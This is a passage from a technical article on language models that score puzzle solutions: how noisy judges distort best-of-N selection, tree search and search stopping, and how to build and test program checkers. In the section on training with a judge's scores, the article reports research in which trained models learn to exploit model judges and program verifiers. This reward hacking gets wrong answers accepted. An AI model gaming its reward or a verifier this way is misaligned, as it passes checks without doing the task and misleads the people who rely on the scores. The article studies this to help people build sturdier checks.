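| Search scored by GPT-4o-mini | 10 | 50 |
| One attempt | 50 | 44 |
| Best of 345 attempts, chosen by exact score | 50 | 76 |

The search with exact scores also averaged 84 on the 50 problems, so the two sets seem about equally hard.

Replacing the checker with a model lowered the search's score by 33 or 34 points, leaving it only slightly better than a single attempt. Exact scores also seem to matter more than the evolutionary steps. The best of 345 attempts, chosen with a checker, scored 32 points higher than a single attempt, and the search added only 8 more.

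The small gain over a single attempt may not come from the judge. Lyria also gives lists of errors to the steps that mix and alter candidates, and a program carries out about 30% of those steps. For tours, the program replaces repeated cities with missing ones. Tang and colleagues don't say whether a checker still supplied the lists of errors in this test. If it did, candidates could have improved even with a judge that scored at random.

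The experiment can't show how accurate a judge needs to be, because Tang and colleagues did not report how far the judges' scores were from the true ones. They also give no separate results for each puzzle. The sample is small, and both judges date from 2024. They conclude that the two models are about equally good at judging, although GPT-4o-mini is better at solving. But both judges used the same prompts, and a judge that follows the tour prompt literally scores every complete tour 0. A fault in the shared prompts could therefore explain why their results are so close.

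### How one inflated score could spread

Judging from the published steps of Lyria's algorithm, a single wrong score could affect a whole search, but Tang and colleagues did not measure this.

Suppose a colouring has four clashes among 18 edges, for a true score of 77.8. The judge misses three of the clashes and returns 94.4, the highest score among the 30 candidates. Lyria automatically makes the highest-scoring candidates parents of the next generation, so the overrated colouring becomes a parent. It also wins any random two-candidate draw it enters for the remaining places.

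The judge scores each new candidate separately. If it overrated a colouring because of a random slip, the colouring's descendants will probably get lower scores and drop out of the search. But if the judge always overlooks the edge between the last two vertices, it will overrate every descendant with a clash there, and the search will favour colourings with that fault.

Lyria also saves every candidate and its score in a pool. At the start of each generation, it replaces the 18 lowest-scoring members of the population with the highest-scoring candidates from the pool, without rescoring them. A colouring that once received too high a score can therefore return in every generation. Relying heavily on the pool can give worse results even when the scores are exact. On ten Sudokus, the average score was 73 when Lyria replaced 30% of the population this way and 62 when it replaced 60%.

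The search stops as soon as a candidate scores 100. The first population and the 15 that follow contain 480 candidates. If the judge wrongly gives 100 to one faulty candidate in 200, and its errors are independent, there is a 91% chance that at least one of 480 faulty candidates will end the search. Even at one in 1,000, the chance is 38%. Scoring a correct candidate too low is less final, because the search continues and may find that solution again.

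If no candidate reaches 100, Lyria returns the one with the highest score it has recorded. A candidate from an early generation with an inflated score can therefore become the final answer even if none of its descendants survive.

### Choosing the highest of many noisy scores

In best-of-N selection, a model produces N candidates, a judge scores them, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Even if the judge's errors average zero, the winner's score will tend to be too high, because candidates that the judge overrates are more likely to win.

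Suppose 30 candidates are each truly worth 80, and the judge's scores vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 10. On average, the highest of the 30 scores will be about 2.04 standard deviations above 80, or about 100. If a candidate truly worth 95 is added, its score will average 95, so it will usually score below at least one of the weaker candidates.

Averaging several independent calls for each candidate reduces the noise. Four calls halve the standard deviation, and sixteen divide it by four.

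| Calls per candidate | Standard deviation | Average top score among the 30 | How often the candidate worth 95 wins | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 32% | 31 |
| 4 | 5 | 90 | 81% | 124 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 85 | over 99% | 496 |

These figures assume that scores can exceed 100. If scores are capped at 100 and each candidate is scored with a single call, at least one of the 30 weaker candidates gets a perfect score about half the time.

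Drawing more candidates makes the problem worse unless some of them are better. If 345 candidates each had a true score of 80 and the model scored each one once, the top score would average about 109 on a scale with no upper limit. When Tang and colleagues used exact scores, Lyria kept improving as they increased the population and the number of generations from 5 to 50. It might not improve as much with a noisy judge, because every extra candidate is another chance for an inflated score.

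Averaging doesn't remove errors that the judge repeats. Let *r* be the share of the error variance that stays the same whenever the judge scores a particular candidate. With a standard deviation of *σ* for one call, the standard deviation of an average of *k* calls is:

*σ* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*)

If *r* is one half and *σ* is 10, even an unlimited number of calls leaves a standard deviation of 7.1. The top score among the weaker candidates still averages about 94, and the candidate worth 95 scores highest only about half the time. An error that is the same for every candidate doesn't change which one scores highest, as long as the scale doesn't cut off the top scores.

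Both outcomes occur in data from real judges. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) used verdicts from eight language models on answers Llama-3.1-70B had written to MATH-500 and to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It compared one verdict from a randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine such verdicts.

On MATH-500, the majority accepted 95.5% of correct answers instead of 93.1%, but also 53.4% of wrong ones instead of 50.7%. The accuracy of the final choice hardly changed. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so asking again mostly repeated the mistake. On GPQA, the majority accepted about a quarter fewer wrong answers, which raised the accuracy of the final choice by 1.2 percentage points with four candidates per question and by 4.8 points with 64.

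In the same data, a score could be good for selection on one task and poor on another. Picking the answer with the highest combined score from many judges was right 86% to 93% of the time on MATH-500, while picking at random among accepted answers was right about 81% of the time. On GPQA, the combined score was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single verdict. Iyengar proved that, as the number of candidates grows, the accuracy of the choice approaches the share of correct answers among those given the judge's highest score. For a puzzle judge that often returns 100, the important figure is therefore the share of its 100s that are correct, not its average error.

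### False positives in repeated sampling

Another common method is to draw several candidates and submit one that the judge accepts. Let *a* be the probability that a candidate is both correct and accepted, and *s* the probability that it is accepted at all. For puzzles of equal difficulty, Iyengar gives the probability of submitting a correct answer after *N* draws as:

(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ)

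The second factor is the chance that the judge accepts at least one candidate. It approaches 1 as *N* grows, so the formula approaches *a*/*s*, the share of accepted candidates that are correct. The table applies the formula to a model that is right 10% of the time and the judge from the earlier example, which accepts 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones.

| Candidates | At least one is correct | The submitted one is correct |
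|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 5 | 41% | 31% |
| 10 | 65% | 43% |
| 30 | 96% | 50% |

After 30 draws, the model has almost certainly produced a correct answer, but the judge still picks a wrong one half the time. With one candidate, the judge can only reduce the success rate, because if it rejects that candidate, there is no other to choose. In Iyengar's data on software repairs, using a language model to filter single attempts lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

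Real problems vary in difficulty, which can make extra attempts harmful. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied models that wrote short programs. They accepted a program if it passed a standard set of tests, and used a much larger set to check whether it was really correct. The models solved easy problems within a few attempts, so later attempts were mostly at hard problems, where a larger share of the accepted programs were wrong.

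Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each accepted program that turned out to be wrong. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four of the Llama and Code Llama models in one comparison, even though extra attempts carried no penalty of their own. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero. They tested only code, but the same could happen with a mixed set of puzzles if the user can't easily detect a wrong answer.

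Stroebl and colleagues also found that weaker models' accepted programs were more often wrong. This is consistent with Iyengar's finding that the standard tests passed 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs but only 1.5% of those from Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. Iyengar's figures are shares of wrong programs, while Stroebl's are shares of accepted ones. A stronger model's wrong programs can be more likely to pass, but it writes far fewer of them. Suppose a strong model is right 90 times in 100 and a weak one 10 times, and the tests pass every correct program. At Iyengar's rates, about 3 of the strong model's 93 accepted programs would be wrong, compared with about 1 of the weak model's 11.

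Drawing more samples doesn't remove this problem in mathematics either. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic grading with manual checks and reported that automatic grading credited too many solutions, however many samples the model drew. The false positive rate was higher on harder problems.

### How accurate a judge must be for tree search

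Tree search, as in Tree of Thoughts, relies on a series of good choices based on judgements of unfinished answers. If a search had to make five choices in a row and the judge got each one right 80% of the time, all five would be right only 33% of the time. If the judge got each one right 90% of the time, all five would be right 59% of the time.

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured the effect with simulated judges. The model CodeLlama-13B wrote database queries and short programs for school mathematics problems. A simulated judge computed the true score, from 0 to 1, then sometimes subtracted it from 1, so that 0.9 became 0.1. The researchers set the judge's accuracy by changing how often this happened.

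One study compared tree search with two simpler methods, picking the best of several complete answers and revising an answer for up to ten rounds. Tree search did worse than both when the judge was 80% accurate or less, and began to do better than them at 90%. Until the judge was perfect, revision usually did no better than picking the best answer. Tree search also took at least 10 to 20 times as long as the other methods.

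Real judges rarely met that standard. GPT-4-Turbo scored a correct query above a wrong one in about 76% of pairs, and a correct mathematics program above a wrong one in 94% of pairs. Tree search with real judges brought negligible gains.

The results for timetables, which are closer to graph colouring, are worse. Li and colleagues had models rank four partly completed and altered timetables by how close each was to a correct one. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5 ranked the best one first 21% to 28% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 34% to 41% of the time.

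The 90% figure is not a general threshold for puzzles. The simulated judges made drastic mistakes, whereas missing one clash among 18 edges changes the score by only 5.6 points. But the simulated mistakes were random, and a search can do worse with a judge that repeatedly gives high scores to candidates with the same fault.

Even a perfect judge didn't always guide the search well. On one set of database problems, tree search failed on 25 that revision solved, and 12 of those failures involved tied scores. Early in a search, every partial query could score 0, so the program had no basis for choosing between them. Puzzle scores that count violations would produce fewer ties.

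### Training on a judge's scores

Scores can also determine which examples a model learns from. Tang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B solve 100 extra puzzles of each type inside Lyria, using exact scores. They kept the initial candidates, the mixing steps whose result scored higher than both parents, and the alterations that raised a score. They then trained Llama 3.2-3B on these examples and ran it inside Lyria.

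| Puzzle | Average score before training | Average score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 10 | 66 |
| Graph colouring | 85 | 93 |
| Tours | 32 | 98 |

Tang and colleagues didn't try this with a model as the judge, but if its scores were noisy, many of the examples would probably teach changes that don't help. When mixing two candidates produces a third of the same true quality, and the judge's errors are independent and equally variable, the third gets the highest score one time in three. Under the same assumptions, an alteration that makes no difference to a candidate's quality scores higher than the original half the time.

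In reinforcement learning, the judge's scores are the reward, so training can make a model better at earning high scores without making it better at the task, a problem called reward hacking. The best evidence from a puzzle comes from *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown. In Countdown, as in the Game of 24, the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, but the target varies. A fixed copy of the same model judged each answer correct or incorrect, and a program measured the true success rate.

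Researchers tried four judging prompts. With each one, the judge at first rejected nearly all wrong answers. As training continued, the model learned to exploit the three less explicit prompts, and the judge began to accept many wrong answers, so the rewards no longer matched the true success rate. With the most explicit prompt, the judge kept rejecting wrong answers throughout. Training with that prompt improved performance by about 20%, roughly as much as training with a program as the judge.

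This is a success for a model judge on a puzzle with exact rules, but Simonds and colleagues refined the prompt over several rounds to reduce false positives and used a program to see which prompts failed. A test before training would not have distinguished between the four, because all of them worked well at the start.

A judge can also be useful despite frequent mistakes. On simple calculus problems, Qwen2.5-7B accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of correct ones, yet training on its verdicts improved the model. On harder problems from a university integration contest, GPT-4o solved only 42%, but training with it as the judge raised a stronger model's score from 50% to 67%. Simonds and colleagues found GPT-4o much harder to exploit than the smaller judge.

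Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, obtained much worse results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. He trained two small Qwen2.5 models with several judges that saw each solution but not the reference answer. The table shows the larger model (1.5 billion parameters) before and after 150 training steps.

| Source of the reward | Correct before | Correct after | Judge accepted before | Judge accepted after |
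|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 43% | 78% | 99% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 61% | 44% | 65% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61% | 59% | 69% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61% | 61% | 66% | 78% |
| Exact answers | 61% | 65% | – | – |

The judges accepted more and more answers while the model got no better, or got much worse. But exact rewards improved the model by 5.4 points in a larger test, so the training method could work. Exact rewards did not clearly improve the smaller model, and its accuracy fell from 33% to 2% with a weak judge of about one billion parameters.

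Larger judges from the same family were harder to fool, but all of them could still be fooled. The Qwen2.5-7B judge accepted an answer whose only error was in the last step, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41. Wang prompted the judge to answer only "Yes" or "No" and computed the reward from the probabilities of those two words, so the judge never wrote out the sum. A judge that lists every edge when checking a graph colouring should be harder to fool in this way, but Wang did not test one.

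The damage can be hard to notice during training. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and judge, the share of sampled answers that were correct rose at first. Wang checked four of these and found that the rise came mostly from the random samples becoming more like the model's most likely answer, which had hardly improved.

A verifier that improves on a fixed test can still be exploited when it is used as a training reward. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) trained a small model specifically to verify mathematics answers. After training, it accepted 62% of correct answers, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. But when it was used to train another model, that model learned to exploit it. Its best average accuracy was 55.6%, barely above the 55.0% achieved with a rule-based checker. A language model without the special verification training worked better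 as a supplement to the rules.

Programs can be exploited in the same way if their checks are incomplete. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes logic tasks in which a model should infer a general rule from labelled examples. Some trained models instead gave answers that passed the check without expressing such a rule. Training could similarly exploit a Sudoku checker that ignores the printed clues.

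## Replacing the judge with a program, or testing it before use

If a puzzle's rules can be stated exactly, a language model can write one program to score every candidate instead of judging each candidate itself. Any mistakes the model makes are then in one short program, where a person can find and fix them, whereas a model acting as judge can make a new mistake on every call. But a fault in the program affects every candidate it applies to, so the program needs testing too.

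### A checker for each puzzle

Ten lines of Python are enough for graph colouring. The program takes the candidate, the number of vertices *n*, the list of edges and the number of allowed colours *k*:

```
def score(candidate, n, edges, k):
    try:
        colours = [int(x) for x in candidate.split(",")]
    except ValueError:
        return 0
    if len(colours) != n:
        return 0
    clashes = sum(colours[a] == colours[b] for a, b in edges)
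    extra = max(0, len(set(colours)) - k)
    return 100 * (1 - clashes/len(edges)) * (1 - extra/(n - k))
```

For the four-vertex graph with three allowed colours, it gives 100 to 0,1,2,0, 75 to 0,1,2,2 and 0 to 0,1,2,3.

A Sudoku checker has four steps:

1. Confirm that the candidate has nine lines of nine digits from 1 to 9.
2. Compare every printed clue with the same cell of the candidate.
3. Count the different digits in each row, column and box, and pass those with nine.
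4. Apply the chosen formula.

A tour checker also has four:

1. Read the list of cities, and drop the last one if it repeats the first.
2. Confirm that every city appears exactly once.
3. Add up the distances, including the leg back to the start.
4. Compare the total with the shortest length, or with a limit if nobody knows the shortest length.

*RLVE* argues for checking a candidate against the puzzle's rules instead of a stored answer. Its Sudoku puzzles come from hiding cells of a complete grid, which can leave more than one solution. Comparison with a stored answer would reject the other valid solutions, while a check of the rules accepts them all. The program also never has to solve the puzzle. In calculus, a program can similarly pick a function, differentiate it and give the model the derivative to integrate, then check the answer without integrating anything itself.

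Of the steps above, only finding the shortest tour requires solving the puzzle. *Solvita* (2026) has a model write checkers for programming problems. One of its prompts suggests a slow but simple search when a problem has a unique answer, and a test of the constraints when it has several. For ten cities, a search through all 181,440 tours is practical.

A solving program can also check a candidate solution. Pati and colleagues give it the puzzle's rules with the candidate's values fixed, and it reports whether the rules can still hold. This method accepts any valid solution and enforces any values the puzzle supplied.

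### How often model-written checkers are right

The closest evidence comes from arrangement puzzles, such as putting five railway stations in an order that satisfies several written rules. *AutoLogi* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2025) used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write programs that check the format and the rules. Three people voted on whether each of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 90 puzzles was correct. The programs' verdicts differed from the vote on 3 answers, while those of GPT-4-Turbo, acting as a judge, differed on 17. All three OpenAI models were of roughly the same generation, so the advantage probably came from using code.

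Two larger studies covered other tasks. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) generated tests for programming contests. A model wrote three versions of each checker and 40 cases with expected verdicts, and the system kept the version that got the most cases right. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write checkers for 222 tasks in which an AI agent calls software tools, changes records or repairs code. The table includes GPT-6 Astra, the highest-scoring model in the study's main comparison.

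| Task | Model | Correct candidates not accepted | Wrong candidates not rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 720 recent contest problems | GPT-5 | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| 7,538 contest problems from earlier collections | o3 | 14.1% | 3.7% |
| 222 agent tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 32.6% | 5.4% |

The contest figures measure the test inputs and the checkers together, so an error may come from either. Choosing among three checkers helped little there, since skipping this step raised the share of correct programs rejected by at most 0.2 percentage points.

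All 19 models in the agent study were better at rejecting wrong candidates than at accepting correct ones. They accepted between 21% and 70% of the correct ones. The average acceptance rate was 79% for tasks that only required checking tool calls, 40% for code repairs and 28% for changes to records. Checking a puzzle candidate is most like checking a tool call, because the checker reads a short text and applies explicit rules, so these averages probably understate how well the same models would do on Sudoku.

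In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, 88% to 96% of the wrong rejections came from checkers that rejected every candidate for their task. Running each of these checkers on one correct candidate would have exposed the fault. The researchers also inspected 16 faulty checkers in detail, and for eight of them the model had finished without a complete correct solution ever passing.

The other eight had passed the model's own tests, but those tests used only solutions of the kind the checker already allowed. A colouring checker that allows only colours 0, 1 and 2 could fail in the same way, because it would accept a test candidate of 0,1,2,0 but later reject the equally good 1,2,3,1. Setting GPT-6 Astra to reason for longer hardly changed the overall results.

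Imperfect checkers can still be useful for training. He, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *ReSyn*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write puzzle generators and checkers from about 100 topics, including graph colouring and the travelling salesman problem. Of roughly 800 attempts, 418 survived filtering. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the results and compared three sources of reward:

| Source of the reward | Score on BIG-Bench Hard |
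|---|---|
| Before training | 65.9% |
| Answers that the model reasoned out in text | 68.8% |
| Answers computed by model-written code | 74.9% |
| Model-written checkers | 75.2% |

On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, code that solved the problem did almost as well as code that checked an answer, so most of the gain came from running a program of either kind. On a harder version of the test, the three trained models scored within half a point of one another.

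### Omitted rules and rejected formats

A checker that omits a rule can look correct for a long time. For example, a travelling salesman tour written as an ordered list of cities is always a single loop, but a set of legs between cities can form several separate loops, so a checker that accepts legs needs a rule against them. Omitting that rule would explain the wrong answer of 50 in the MAMO puzzle described earlier.

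In *Beyond Objective Equivalence*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) tested for such omissions in model-written programs that plan delivery routes. Comparing only the cost of the best route can miss an omitted rule, because that route may obey the rule anyway. They therefore checked that each program accepted one correct solution and rejected several others, each of which broke one kind of rule. Using these tests to filter a model's training examples, and then to reward it during reinforcement learning, raised its success rate on 700 routing problems from 89% to 93%. The programs were solvers, but the tests work just as well for a checker.

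Each wrong candidate should break only one rule. If a Sudoku grid has both an altered clue and a repeated digit, a checker with no clue test will still reject it, and the omission stays hidden. The following candidates isolate the main rules of the three puzzles:

| Rule | Candidate that breaks only this rule |
|---|---|
| Sudoku clues | The solution with every 1 and 2 exchanged |
| Sudoku columns | The solution with two neighbouring blanks swapped within a row and box |
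| Sudoku rows | The solution with two neighbouring blanks swapped within a column and box |
| Sudoku boxes | For a puzzle with no clues, the digits 1 to 9 in order, moved one place further along in each row |
| Colour limit | A separate colour for every vertex |
| One visit per city | 0,1,1,2,3,0 |
| A single loop | The legs 1–4, 4–1, 2–3 and 3–2 |

Even single faults can miss errors that appear only when several rules interact, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge.

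The tests used to validate a checking program also need to be checked. Yin and colleagues altered or removed one check in a program at a time and required at least one test candidate to receive a different verdict. For example, if removing Sudoku's box rule changes no verdict, the test set needs another grid. They applied this and five other tests to the checkers that came with existing benchmarks, and dropped 45 of the 267 tasks because of faults. In 35 of those, the checker had counted skipped tests as passes.

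Some checkers omit rules on purpose. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses one for ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles about which features belong to which house. The program tests whether the answer has the right layout and permitted values, but does not check it against the clues. Its rejections are therefore reliable, but an answer it accepts may still be wrong. A Sudoku checker that doesn't test whether the answer keeps the given digits is also incomplete, and it does harm only when someone treats its acceptance as proof that the answer is correct.

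Checkers also reject correct answers because of how a model writes them. Vasileva audited the 55,962 failures that 30 programs reported in the writing study described earlier. In 3,721 cases, the main text obeyed the rule, but the model had added a remark that broke it, such as a note that it had avoided the letter "j". A puzzle checker that reads the whole reply could fail a correct grid because of the sentence introducing it. In another 234 cases, the program accepted only one stored solution to a puzzle that had several.

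Puzzles with several solutions are easy to overlook. *CodeContests+* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of the problems on Codeforces, a programming contest site, have more than one valid answer and need special checking. *SymStep* (2026) reports finding two such puzzles in its own collection of logic puzzles, which were meant to have unique solutions.

For small puzzles, a program can try every possible candidate. Zhu and colleagues did this with their arrangement puzzles and found that no arrangement passed in 23% of the Chinese puzzles and 11% of the English ones, so either the puzzle or its checker was wrong. This won't detect an omitted rule, which lets more arrangements pass, but comparing two separately written checkers can. On a nine-vertex graph, both can score all 19,683 colourings in moments. If their scores differ, at least one checker is wrong, but matching scores could mean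 that both contain the same mistake.

Comparing the finished program with the problem's original wording also helps. *ComBench* (2026), a set of olympiad-level combinatorics problems, has a model check whether the code still tests the problem's original claim. If it doesn't, the restated task goes back for rewriting, or just the code if the task was restated correctly. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) describes a typical mismatch, in which a program assigns customers to warehouses without requiring those warehouses to be open. Running the program on a tiny example takes milliseconds and can reveal the mistake.

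### Dividing the work between a model and a program

A program may not be able to read a candidate solution written in ordinary prose, but a model can extract the solution and leave the counting to the program. For an exam timetable, the model would turn each sentence into an exam and a time slot, and the program would look for students with two exams at once.

Extraction can also introduce errors. In *SATBench* (2025), a model judged written solutions to logic puzzles. People checked 100 of its judgements and found 93 correct. In the others, the main fault was that the model had not extracted all the values. A program can catch this by confirming that every exam has a slot and asking again if one is missing. This check can't catch an extraction that is complete but wrong, so the model should also quote the words that support each entry, and the program can confirm that they appear in the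 candidate. Quoting also makes it harder for the model to repair a faulty timetable while copying it.

A small change in how answers are extracted can affect a score as much as a better model. He and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B scored 62.7% on BIG-Bench Hard in an earlier study. When they asked for the answer inside fixed markers and accepted simple variations in wording, the score rose to 70.4%. Pati and colleagues use an even simpler method, which is to have the solver write its answer in a fixed format from the start.

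In another arrangement, the model lists violations and a program checks each one. This removes every false clash from a colouring judge's list, but it can't find clashes the model missed, because the program checks only what is on the list.

GPT-4's four critiques from the 2023 colouring study, all about one graph with 17 edges, show the effect. Keeping only the confirmed clashes would give these scores:

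| Colouring | Real clashes | Confirmed clashes | True score | Score from confirmed clashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 82 | 94 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 94 | 100 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 88 | 88 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 88 | 94 |

With confirmation, the score can be too high but never too low. Overscoring is the more dangerous error for a search that stops at 100. Here, the search would end at the second colouring, which still contains a clash.

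For colouring, a program that can confirm one clash can just as easily check every edge, so the model adds nothing. Using a model to find violations and a program to confirm them is more useful when violations are hard to find but easy to confirm. For example, a model might produce a shorter tour than the one being judged. The program then only has to check that the new tour is complete and add up its legs. If the model doesn't produce a shorter tour, the original may still not be the shortest.

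A program can also check the exact rules while a model judges the rest. *Agent World Model* (2026) compared agents of three sizes trained with rewards from a model alone, from code alone, and from a model that also received the code's results. On one test of tool use, the smallest agent scored 52%, 56% and 65%, in that order, and the largest scored 65%, 65% and 70%. Code alone sometimes marked good work as wrong because the simulated software had faults. A Sudoku grid has no such faults, so adding a model to a tested Sudoku checker is unlikely to help. A model may be more useful for an exam timetable with vague preferences, which is closer to the agent tasks.

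Letting a model write a new program for each puzzle is riskier than reusing one tested checker. In *SymStep*, a Claude Haiku model had one attempt to write a complete solving program for each of 14 logic puzzles, and solved none. Solving is harder than checking, but any new program can also introduce mistakes. Pati and colleagues found that access to Python helped most models, though the score of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 39.5% to 36.5%. Cutting the limit from eight rounds of tool use to four lowered some models' scores by as much as 37 points.

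### Building a test for the judge

Sometimes a program can't replace the judge, for instance because nobody can turn the preferences in an email into exact rules. Developers can still test the judge on puzzles where a checker supplies the true scores. Poor results on the puzzles are a clear warning, but good results don't guarantee that the judge will score solutions to the email task accurately, so the test should also include some real cases scored by people.

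| Test candidates | What they reveal |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 planted violations | Invented, missed and miscounted violations |
| Missing entries, extra entries and values outside the range | Weak format checking |
| Valid grids with altered clues | A judge that ignores the puzzle |
| Correct answers written in other permitted ways | A judge that accepts only one form |
| Answers from the judge's own model and from other models | Leniency towards familiar mistakes |

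Planting an exact number of violations takes some care. When Stechly and colleagues gave one vertex a neighbour's colour, they created 1.9 clashes on average. A safer method is to recolour vertices at random, count the clashes with a checker and keep the colourings with the right number. The graph should also have a correct colouring, which the designer can guarantee by colouring the vertices first and then adding edges only between vertices of different colours.

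A full Sudoku grid can't have just one failing row, column or box, so planted errors should be counted as wrong cells. The checker can then record how many rows, columns and boxes fail. For complete travelling salesman tours, the equivalent measure is excess length, and the test can use tours as close as possible to 0%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% longer than the shortest.

The test should include answers from real models because their mistakes differ from random ones. Any comparison of how the judge scores its own model's answers and other answers should use groups with similar numbers of violations. Otherwise, the judge may seem lenient towards its own model only because that model's mistakes are harder to spot.

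Some tests of the judge don't need a true score. Reversing a tour doesn't change its length when distances are the same in both directions, and renaming the colours doesn't change the clashes in a colouring. If the judge's average score over several calls shifts noticeably after either change, something other than quality is affecting it.

The judge should score each candidate three to five times, in separate conversations, with the same prompt and settings as in real use. This is enough to distinguish consistent mistakes from occasional ones. Testers should break down the results by number of violations and puzzle size. If a judge counts correctly on 98% of nine-vertex graphs and 40% of 50-vertex graphs, the average of 69% is far from its accuracy on either size. Anyone who changes the prompt after seeing the results needs new candidates for the final test, because the new prompt may work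 only on the old ones.

### How many candidates are enough

Suppose a judge accepts all of 100 correct candidates. Its observed false negative rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If the true rate is *p* and the errors are independent, the chance of seeing no rejections among *n* correct candidates is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence:

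*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

| Correct candidates, none rejected | Highest false negative rate still allowed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

With 100 candidates, the rate could therefore be as high as about 3%. If the judge had rejected three of the 100, the limit would be 7.6%. By the same calculation, Zhu and colleagues' checkers, with three disagreements in 90, could have a true rate of up to about 8%.

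Only different candidates count towards *n*. Scoring one colouring 100 times measures how consistently the judge scores it. Scoring 100 colourings of the same graph is better, but the results aren't fully independent because the judge may misread the same edge in all of them. The limit also applies separately to each combination of violation count and puzzle size. A test with five violation counts, three sizes and 100 candidates per combination needs 1,500 candidates, or 4,500 calls if the judge scores each one three times.

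Comparing how a judge treats different models' answers takes a larger sample than many people expect. If a judge accepts 25 of 100 wrong answers from its own model and 10 of 100 from another, the difference is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The test would show that the judge is more lenient towards its own model's answers, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 25 points.

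The same formula applies to wrong candidates and the false positive rate. If only 1 candidate in 100 is correct and the judge accepts every correct one, lowering the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the correct share of accepted candidates from about half to about 91%. To show that the rate is no higher than 0.1%, the judge would have to be tested on about 3,000 wrong candidates and reject them all.

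### Which measure matters for which use

A filter's usefulness depends on the share of accepted candidates that are correct. Test sets usually contain a much higher proportion of correct candidates than real use does, so this share and the verifier gain must be recalculated for real use from the judge's false positive rate, its false negative rate and the expected proportion of correct candidates. The false negative rate determines how many correct candidates the filter rejects.

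For **ranking**, the useful measure is how often the judge puts the better of two candidates for the same puzzle first, especially when they differ by only one or two violations. Mixing puzzles or including many very poor candidates inflates this figure. A constant error in the scores is harmless because it doesn't change the order, but ties between unequal candidates make the ranking worse.

If the judge gives a wrong candidate a perfect score, the search can stop too early. To keep the chance of this below 5% over 480 wrong candidates, the judge could make this mistake no more than about once in 9,400 wrong candidates. Showing that it meets this standard would take a test on about 28,000 wrong candidates with no perfect scores, which is rarely practical. A program or a person should therefore check any candidate that gets a perfect score before the search stops.

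**Reporting a benchmark** depends on bias, and on whether the bias is the same for every model under comparison. If a judge accepts a share *t* of correct answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, the true success rate can be estimated as:

(share accepted − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

For example, if the judge accepts 95% of correct answers (*t*), 5% of wrong ones (*f*) and 59% of a model's answers overall, the model's estimated accuracy is 60%. The correction needs separate error rates for each model. Suppose two models are each right half the time and the judge accepts 95% of correct answers from both, but 25% of the wrong answers from its own model and 10% from the other. The published scores would be 60% and 52.5%, and the difference would be due entirely to the judge.
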